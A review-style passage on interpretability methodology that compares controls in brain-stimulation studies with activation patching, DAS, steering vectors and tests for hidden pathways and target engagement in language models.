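Groen, Silson and colleagues (2021), in *Theta-burst TMS of lateral occipital cortex reduces BOLD responses across category-selective areas*, used both a control site and sham stimulation. They were studying connections between brain areas that respond most strongly to pictures of scenes. They targeted one of these areas, the occipital place area, and used the nearby occipital face area, which responds most strongly to faces, as the control site. Each of 16 participants had three sessions, one for each site and one sham, in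 an order that varied between people. Stimulation consisted of 900 pulses in 60 seconds. Before and after stimulation, participants viewed pictures of scenes, buildings, objects and faces in a scanner.

Groen and colleagues predicted that stimulating the scene site, but not the face site, would reduce the response to scenes in other scene areas. One of these, the parahippocampal place area, responded less after stimulation of the scene site than after sham. However, it also responded less after stimulation of the face site, by a numerically larger amount, and the reduction extended to every type of picture. A downstream face area showed the same pattern. Groen and colleagues write that if sham had been the only comparison, they could have interpreted the result as evidence that the scene site plays a key role in routing visual information through the scene network.

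The result removes the reason for thinking that the scene site is special, but it doesn't prove that the site lacks such a role. The face site lies closer to the downstream areas, and the two sites may belong to a common network, so the control was not inert. Evidence of target engagement was also mixed. The average response within the stimulated areas did not change, but a more fine-grained analysis found a local decrease at the scene site.

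Friehs, Ferrante and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation success!?*, tested how quickly people can cancel an action. Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if they heard a beep, which came on about a quarter of trials. The researchers stimulated two areas at the front of the brain that they believed to be involved in stopping. They expected stimulation of either one to impair performance and stimulation of both to impair it most. Instead, the 30 participants stopped faster in all three conditions:

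| Condition | Estimated time needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Sham | 279 ms |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | 233 ms |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 233 ms |
| Both areas | 235 ms |

Sham was always the first session, so every comparison with it also compares a first attempt with a later one. Friehs and colleagues consider a practice effect unlikely, because earlier studies found little improvement on this task without intensive training, but they concede they can't rule it out. The order of the other three sessions varied, and their results did not differ from one another, so there is no evidence that the choice of area mattered. Stimulating a site outside the stopping network, in the same rotation, could have tested whether stimulation anywhere would have produced the same times.

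### Compensation after damage

In Otchy's experiments, silencing an area made it look more important than it was, whereas compensation makes an area look less important. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one have only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. A researcher who removed one area at a time and waited might conclude that neither is needed.

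*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case in mice that hold a planned movement in mind. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

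Recovered behavior doesn't imply that the original mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of songbirds disrupted their song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang almost as before, but some activity in HVC remained abnormal.

### What carries over to artificial networks

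Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience for a set of principles about inferring mechanisms in artificial networks, which they number from 0 to 5:

- Principle 0: every result depends partly on how the researcher measures it.
- Principle 1: the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, is a hypothesis.
- Principle 2: a network may represent information that it does not use in its computation.
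- Principle 3: showing that a component affects behavior leaves open what the component does.
- Principle 4: knowing what each component does leaves open how those roles depend on one another.
- Principle 5: researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, then reconsider the unit of explanation.

These are proposals, not experimental findings. The third is based on a comparison between Otchy's finches and language models in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head. In both cases, the measured effect includes both the target's contribution and the reaction of everything downstream. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects and which quantities it should leave unchanged.

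Network edits are exact and repeatable, which removes several difficulties of brain stimulation. The model doesn't improve with practice between runs, and there is no coil sensation to control for. A sham edit that adds zero returns the original output, so it tests little beyond the code. The useful counterpart of Groen's second site is a nonzero edit of the same size as the one being tested, for instance along a random direction.

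Exact delivery does not make an edit selective, however, as the patch from "the pilots" showed by changing both number and kind. Networks can also have permissive components. Suppose a later unit receives a signal s, which is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones, and another component always adds c = 3. The score for "are" over "is" is

max(0, s + c) − 3

This correctly gives 2 for plurals and −2 for singulars. Setting c to zero changes the scores to −1 and −3, so the network writes "is" after every subject, even though c carries no information about number. Patching in the value of c from another sentence shows this immediately, because that value is also 3 and the verb stays the same. Quintana and colleagues needed more than two weeks of testing to draw a comparable distinction in mice. However, the patching result covers only the sentences tested, because c might vary on others.

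Neural networks can also compensate for damage, but not in the same way as brains. Brains adjust over hours or days, but a trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so ablating a component on a thousand inputs in a row gives the network no chance to recover. Further training would give it that chance, but could also teach it a new way to produce the answer, which is the confound that Otchy and colleagues avoided by withholding practice. Without training, a network can still compensate within a single run, because later layers compute their outputs from the edited activations. This may be why removing the name-copying head in GPT-2 small has so little effect, since backup heads do similar work. Researchers can test for this compensation by repeating the ablation with the later components held at their values from the undisturbed run.

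## Interventions that work through pathways the model does not normally use

In the rewired verb network, steering opened a hidden pathway only when it was strong enough to push the activation outside its usual range. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an edit can open such a pathway even when it only copies a value from one ordinary run into another.

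Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. An input x produces three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit is *causally disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but stays at zero on every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

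Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in one direction from a run on 3. If h is the activation in the first run, s the activation in the second and v a direction of length 1, the patch gives

h′ = h + ((s − h)·v)v

With h = (1, 0, 1), s = (3, 0, 3) and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the patch adds (1, 1, 0). The activation becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The researcher would expect this output if the direction (1, 1, 0) held the value of x. But the third unit, which normally carries x, is still at 1, so the increase came entirely from the dormant second unit.

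The direction works because it combines a unit whose activation differs between the runs with a unit that influences the output. Patching either unit alone would leave the output at 1. DAS training does not penalize such combinations.

Many dimensions of a transformer MLP's hidden activation are disconnected, meaning that they have no effect on what the MLP writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. These dimensions form the *null space* of the MLP's output weights. To test whether a patching effect comes from a disconnected part of a direction activating a dormant one, we can remove the part that lies in the null space and patch along the rest. If it does, the effect should mostly disappear.

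### The illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model must name whoever appears only once in the prompt. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-copying heads in later layers read it. They used DAS to look for this signal in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after layer 8.

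The table shows what share of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the patched model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
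| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream has no null space shared by all later components, so for that column the researchers used the dimensions that three name-copying heads do not use to compute their attention.

In the bottom row, replacing the MLP's whole activation with one from a real run slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, even though the whole activation includes the direction along which patching removed 46.7 percent of that preference. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the test sentences used names, objects and templates absent from training.

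The researchers also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the search's success depends on the MLP's position in the network. The MLP's hidden units receive the signal from the residual stream, so some disconnected direction varies with the signal, and another direction can write it back. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in almost any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it.

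DAS also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed factual recall. Patching along them from a sentence about the Colosseum made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared after removing the null-space part of the directions or patching the whole MLP activation instead.

This may explain the earlier finding that ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. ROME changes a fact by making a small permanent edit to an MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit closely resembles an edit to activations along one direction. Without the null-space part of that direction, the activation edit produced less than a thousandth of the largest possible shift toward the new answer. Successfully editing a fact through a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored it.

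### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept that the effect exists but reject the name "illusion".

They argue that the null-space test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), the unit that carries x. Removing its null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 3 into x = 1 along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.4, only a fifth of the intended change.

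That result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Stretching it to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires, gives the activation (1, 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled test isn't useful in this network either, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes it. The network has only one output, so removing the null space from either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). This makes the example too small to show whether the test works, a problem that an MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have.

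Their broader objection is harder to dismiss. Natural activations usually vary partly within the null space, so a direction that follows this variation will often have a part there. Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP effect will be common, but consider it a fact about the geometry of representations. The three-unit network can be rewritten in other coordinates as

y = x − x + x

In this description, the direction (1, 1, 0) carries one copy of x, a second direction cancels it, and the third unit carries another copy. The patch changes only the first copy. Both descriptions give the same output for every input.

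Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and concede that there is no settled definition of the true explanation. But they find it implausible that every MLP along such a path would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weight result supports them, since the same apparent mechanism appeared in an untrained MLP.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from language models. Intervening on the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, although the unedited model gets 91.6 percent right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

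The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so any direction that produced one particular word would succeed. Such a direction would probably not transfer to other facts, and Wu and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation.

Much of this dispute does not matter for a claim about mechanism. Patching the whole MLP activation shows, without choosing coordinates, that the MLP does not pass the position of the name to later layers on ordinary inputs. This holds whether the MLP contains no relevant signal or two signals that cancel. Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation also raises a question about the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching this direction has a larger effect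 than patching the whole stream (140.7 percent against 123.6 percent).

### Harmless and harmful departures

No input to the three-unit network produces the patched activation (2, 1, 1). Grant and colleagues show why activations like this are hard to avoid when patching. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point gives a point r√2 from the center, outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every point made by combining coordinates this way.

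They also measured how far three methods shift language model activations from natural ones: adding a difference between average activations, DAS, and replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. With each method, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from one another.

Such a departure can be harmless. A change within a layer's null space does not affect that layer's output. Later layers may also use only the sign of a value, in which case an unusual size makes no difference. A departure is harmful to a claim about the natural mechanism if it opens a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues construct a small network where this happens. It takes four numbers and computes three units:

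- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the edit adds this vector to each B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
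|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds on both B activations, but the 100 percent success rate does not show that it works through a different unit each time. On the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. On the second, it works through unit 1, which also identifies one of the natural A activations.

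An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a signal from the surrounding context to the same network. After the edit to the first B activation, the network answers A when the context signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without the edit, no signal below 1 produces C. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

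Unit 3 doesn't undermine a claim about the intervention's effect, but a claim about the model's mechanism that relied on it would be wrong. Even a change in the null space can mislead a researcher who studies individual weights, because the weights' separate contributions change while their total stays the same.

### Keeping edits near natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty during DAS training. After a swap, the edited activation should represent a particular combination of values, such as a plural subject that refers to a thing. The researcher averages natural activations from inputs with that combination and penalizes the distance between the edited activation and this average.

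In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers trained DAS using only a version of this penalty, restricted to the directions that carry the variables. The distance between the edited and natural distributions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. The directions it found also worked better on groups of classes not used in training.

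The method has several limits:

- It shrinks harmless departures along with harmful ones, and a small departure can still open a hidden pathway.
- It relies on the hypothesized algorithm to decide which natural activations belong together.
- An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. In the network above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at zero and would count as class B.

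Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for recognizing harmful departures from the natural distribution. Until one exists, they ask researchers to report how far their edits leave that distribution and to test the edits in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice by measuring that distance and repeating the edit at five depths and on three sets of prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates part of the check. It labels a patch harmful if the patched activation is statistically far from natural ones and the patch has a sizable effect. That rule would be reliable only if the distance measured where an edit is made revealed which pathway the edit used.

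### Planting hidden pathways

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, by Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, tests whether distance reveals which pathway an edit works through. In an unmodified model, nobody knows which successful edits work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), two sizes of Pythia (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion). The models had two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

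Each configuration contains 24 planted units. A unit receives the input x of a later MLP and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's decisions don't change. Half of the directions are ones along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can reach the threshold by overshooting. Natural activations barely vary along the other half. Some units push toward the answer that a researcher would expect from the edit, and others push in a random direction.

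The pathways come in four kinds:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that act directly on the answer.
- *Hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the drive over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

To test whether an edit depends on a planted pathway, Liu and Chen rerun it with the pathways switched off. If the edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it was a wrong-mechanism success. The study covers 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which have no planted pathways, for comparison. The edits include whole-activation patches, DAS, mixtures of DAS with random directions, and differences between averages at up to five times their natural size.

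### Distance at the site and clamping downstream

A detector should give wrong-mechanism successes higher scores than genuine ones. Liu and Chen measure this with the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones in every model. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations, probably because a planted pathway can change the answer after a small overshoot, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger push. This pattern partly reflects how strong the researchers made the planted pathways, so naturally occurring ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that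 an edit can stay close to natural activations and work through the wrong mechanism.

A large distance doesn't prove harm either. When Liu and Chen set each distance measure to catch 90 percent of the harmful edits in a small artificial network, the measures also flagged 93 to 100 percent of harmless changes in the null space. A test from Grant and colleagues adds the unnatural part of an edit to other natural activations and checks whether their outputs change. It did much better in the small network, but in the language models its AUROC varied from 0.23 to 0.87.

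The alternative that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the edit. They call it Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron separately for each answer.
2. Apply the edit and note the answer.
3. Run the edited model again, layer by layer, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
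4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

If LD is the logit difference after the edit and LD* is the logit difference with the neurons clamped, then

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD*)) / (median size of LD on ordinary prompts)

In the rewired verb network, clamping removes the excess that steering at α = 2 added, and the score falls from 2 back to −2. Dividing this loss of 4 by the usual margin of 2 gives an HPC of 2. Patching from "the keys" produces no excess, so its HPC is 0.

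The next table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks. The last column is for a variant that first moves each later layer's activation toward combinations found in similar ordinary runs, to catch unusual combinations of individually normal neuron activations.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | HPC with ranges | HPC with natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
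| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The good results in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that determined the correct label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these rows mainly as a check that the method works at all.

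In-range pathways are harder to detect. On the three larger models, ordinary HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70. The variant scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen, where no detector in the study was reliably better than guessing.

The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC of ordinary HPC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They draw conclusions only from averages over many configurations.

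### What trained searches find

DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on pronoun-task models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, a planted pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 percent of its successes. High interchange accuracy in these models was therefore not evidence that DAS had found the natural mechanism.

The results for verb agreement were more mixed. In GPT-2, at most 7 percent of the successes relied mainly on such pathways, perhaps because the natural signal in that model is strong and easy to find. The share was 17 to 26 percent in Pythia-1.4B, 46 to 47 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. More flexible alignment maps would give a search even more ways to reach the intended answer.

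The researchers also tried to make DAS fail by barring it from the direction it had found in the unmodified model and from the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples when one of the three easily visible kinds of pathway was present. Most of those successes, and all of them in GPT-2, came mainly from the planted pathways.

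In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely corrected unrestricted DAS. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on a visible planted pathway fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not correct the restricted search, where at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways. It can steer a search toward the natural mechanism only if the search's restrictions don't exclude that mechanism.

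### How common hidden pathways are in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong. To measure how often it does, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the unmodified models, adding the indirect-object task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted successful edits with an HPC above 1, where clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For whole-activation patches, ordinary DAS and differences between averages, these edits made up at most 0.8 percent of successful edits in any model and task.

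Restricted DAS was also usually clean. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples when the researchers excluded the known DAS direction and the direction of greatest variation. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This suggests that the natural signal spans several directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect, and that an intervention can succeed outside the main ones without using a hidden pathway.

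Qwen was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns exceeded the threshold, all at the last token. These are candidates, not confirmed cases, because HPC also counts the margin an edit gains by driving a natural pathway too hard, even if clamping would not change the answer, and these edits had unusually large margins.

The low rates elsewhere cover only some kinds of pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 percent of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway was one of the three visible kinds, but at most 2.6 percent when it was in-range. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other token positions.

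*Whose Effect Is It?* compares learned patches with whole-activation patches at the same site in unmodified models, on natural tasks. It finds that the learned patches produce effects that the whole-activation patches do not, mostly in attention. Each learned patch replaces only one part of the difference between two natural activations, so the edit is never longer than the full difference.

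## Target engagement: whether the edit changes the intended variable

An edit may not change the variable the researcher had in mind, even if it works through ordinary neurons. Unlike a drug or a magnetic pulse, the edit certainly reaches its site, because the researcher sets the numbers there. But it is uncertain how later layers use those numbers.

Researchers can check this in three ways, listed from weakest to strongest:

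- Independent readout: a measure of the variable that played no part in building the edit changes as intended.
- Predicted consequences: later computation changes in the ways that the variable's meaning implies, including ways the researcher did not build into the edit.
- Natural change: the edit resembles the change that the network itself makes when the variable takes the new value.

In the rewired verb network, steering at α = 2 passes the readout check because any sensible classifier for number would label the activation (2, 4) as plural. But it fails the comparison with the natural change, because patching from "the keys" leaves the verb at "is".

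### Readouts that played no part in the edit

Many edits start from a probe, a classifier that predicts the variable from the activation. Suppose a linear probe gives an activation h the score h·w, where higher scores mean plural. If the edit adds αw, the score changes by

(h + αw)·w − h·w = α(w·w)

This is positive for any positive α and any nonzero w, even if w is random or tracks sentence length instead of number. A readout along the edited direction therefore confirms little more than that the code ran correctly.

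Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate validation probes to avoid this problem. They edited activations in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They built the edits from 40 percent of the sentences, trained the validation probes on another 40 percent, and tested on the rest. One validation probe read whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, which the edit was supposed to change. Another read whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") was singular or plural, which the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

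*Completeness* measures how closely the first probe's reading matches the intended one. For an edit from singular to plural, completeness is the probability p that the probe assigns to plural. For an edit that removes number, the ideal p is 0.5 and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. *Selectivity* measures how little the reading of the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change. The scores below are for BERT's final layer.

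| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Move the activation to the other side of several linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Remove the directions that the linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Even the edit with perfect completeness disturbed the representation of the other noun, and no method did well in every layer. More complete edits generally changed BERT's choice of verb more, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number.

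The low completeness in the bottom row may be partly an artifact. That edit uses the same linear probes as the edit in the top row. But Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without one and may be inaccurate on them. Probes could be inaccurate on other off-distribution edits for the same reason. Even two probes trained on separate data aren't fully independent, because both can detect a feature that accompanies number but that the model doesn't use.

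Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, build their edits without a probe, partly because a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses. To make a model continue "The key" with "are", they repeatedly move the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This creates the same circularity at the output, because the edit is chosen to favor "are", so a change of verb is weak evidence that the subject's number changed. They also report completeness and selectivity, which do not have this problem.

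### Editing a state that the model updates

A subject's grammatical number affects more than one word. If an edit makes the subject plural, the model should also prefer "open" to "opens" and later refer to the subject as "they". An edit that only makes the token "are" more likely would have neither effect. If the variable follows an exact rule, the researcher can make more precise predictions by working out what should happen after each edit.

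Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, created such a variable by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a list of moves. The state consists of two visible digits and a hidden bit. Each move flips one of the visible digits, so the order of the moves doesn't affect them, but it does affect the hidden bit. The researchers used two sets of rules, which come from two mathematical groups called Q8 and D8. With a suitable choice of labels, D8 includes these moves:

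- Q flips the first digit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first digit was 1.
- T flips the second digit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first digit is 1.
- W undoes Q. It flips the first digit, and it flips the hidden bit if the first digit was 0.

From 00 with a hidden bit of 0, Q followed by T leads to 11 with a hidden bit of 1. T followed by Q also leads to 11, but with a hidden bit of 0.

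The model learned to write down the state after every move before giving the final state. In the main experiment, Shih and colleagues gave it a correct written trace up to some point. They then edited the residual stream in layer 12 of 28, at the token for the current hidden bit, without changing the text of the trace. The edit was restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional stream, and they call the part of the activation in this subspace a *register*. Within it, they subtracted the average activation for the actual state and added the average for the state with the opposite hidden bit, using averages computed beforehand from separate examples.

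Suppose the trace gives the state as 11 with a hidden bit of 1, and the edit changes the bit to 0. The next hidden bit should then be as follows:

| Next move | If the model uses the original bit | If the model uses the edited bit |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only pushed the model toward writing 1 would match the last column after T but not after W.

A readout check would be useless here because the edited token is the hidden bit itself, and a probe can read it perfectly even in a model not trained on the task. Shih and colleagues instead relied on three tests of what the model did next, and repeated them with Mistral-7B, a model from another company.

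| Test | Qwen, Q8 | Qwen, D8 | Mistral, Q8 | Mistral, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of next bits that follow from the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Swapped move | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting continuation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In both groups, flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it afterward. A model that applied the rules correctly but ignored the edit would therefore score close to 0 in the first row, not 0.5. In Qwen, edits in random subspaces of the same dimension scored about 0.02.

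The swapped-move control keeps the edited state but changes the next move to one that should produce the opposite bit. The score is the share of answers that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the other move. It would be zero if the edit made the model write the same bit regardless of the move.

The conflicting-continuation control tests whether the edit supplies the next answer along with the state. The model reads the whole list of moves before it writes the trace, so its activation at the current state could already contain that answer. The researchers therefore took the new state from a single real run in which the next hidden bit was the opposite of the one that the current move should produce. In Q8, Qwen's answer fit the current move in 80 percent of cases and the donor run in 20 percent. In D8, the split was 90 to 10. This control is also evidence about the natural change,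 because the model itself produced the donor activation, and in Q8 it worked as well as the edit based on averages.

Qwen's later layers read the edited bit through identifiable attention connections. In Q8, ablating a single connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94 percent of the model's preference for the edited state's continuation. In D8, the route was more spread out, and ablating four connections removed 69 percent.

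The edit was less reliable when Qwen wrote the trace itself. The next bit followed from the edited state in 90 percent of cases in D8 but only 66 percent in Q8, below the 70 percent threshold the researchers had set in advance. These figures include only traces that were correct up to the edited token, which were 77 percent of the total in D8 and 46 percent in Q8.

Shih and colleagues credit training on written traces with making the state editable. In both the original models and versions trained only to give the final state, the next bit followed from the edited state only about half the time. For Qwen in Q8, this comparison is weaker than it looks, because probes could barely detect the next hidden bit in either model (54 and 52 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50). A model that can't compute the next state will score about 50 percent on this test whether or not it has a usable register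 for the current one.

### Function vectors and the natural change

Most tasks have no variable with an exact update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test for function vectors. These are a common kind of steering vector meant to make a model perform a task such as translation. Researchers build one by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads, recorded while the model performs the task.

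They built a function vector for the Q8 task. It produced the intended next state on 64.3 percent of new examples, not far below the 80 percent for the register edit, but only 5.7 to 13.4 percent of its squared length lay in the register's 16 dimensions. They conclude that the vector does not directly write to the register.

Their figures leave some doubt about this. A random vector would have only about 0.4 percent of its squared length in those dimensions. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.254 (1 would mean the same direction). Multiplying the length ratio by the cosine similarity suggests that the function vector moved the activation about 0.56 of the way along the register edit, which might be enough to flip the bit. The researchers could test this by removing that part of the function vector and steering with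 the rest.

In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate words from English to Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a query. A shuffled version of the prompt mixed up the examples' answers, so "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". The researchers edited the last token of the shuffled prompts and measured how far the model's preference moved toward the correct answer.

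If the function vector recreates the state that the model reaches on the correct prompt, two other edits should work as well: copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer, and scaling the vector down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. In the table, a score of 1 is the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. That edit is almost certain to work because it also replaces the activation that determines the first token of the answer.

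| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answers without recreating the model's own state at that layer.

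The choice of layer may explain part of this result. The vectors came from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the researchers added them at layers 7 and 8. At that depth, the model may not yet have gathered task information at the last token, so there may have been no task state for the vector to copy. The vector could still resemble something the model produces later. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), activations from just before a model produces a behavior make better steering vectors than activations averaged over the finished text. This suggests that effective vectors draw on the computation that leads up to the behavior, even if researchers apply them at unnatural strengths.

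In one of two further experiments on what happens after the edit, the researchers added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network.

In the other experiment, the models answered with one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers switched which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment 93 percent of the time and Llama 70 percent. The vector's effect did not switch with the labels, although it should have if the vector were a general signal for the correct answer.

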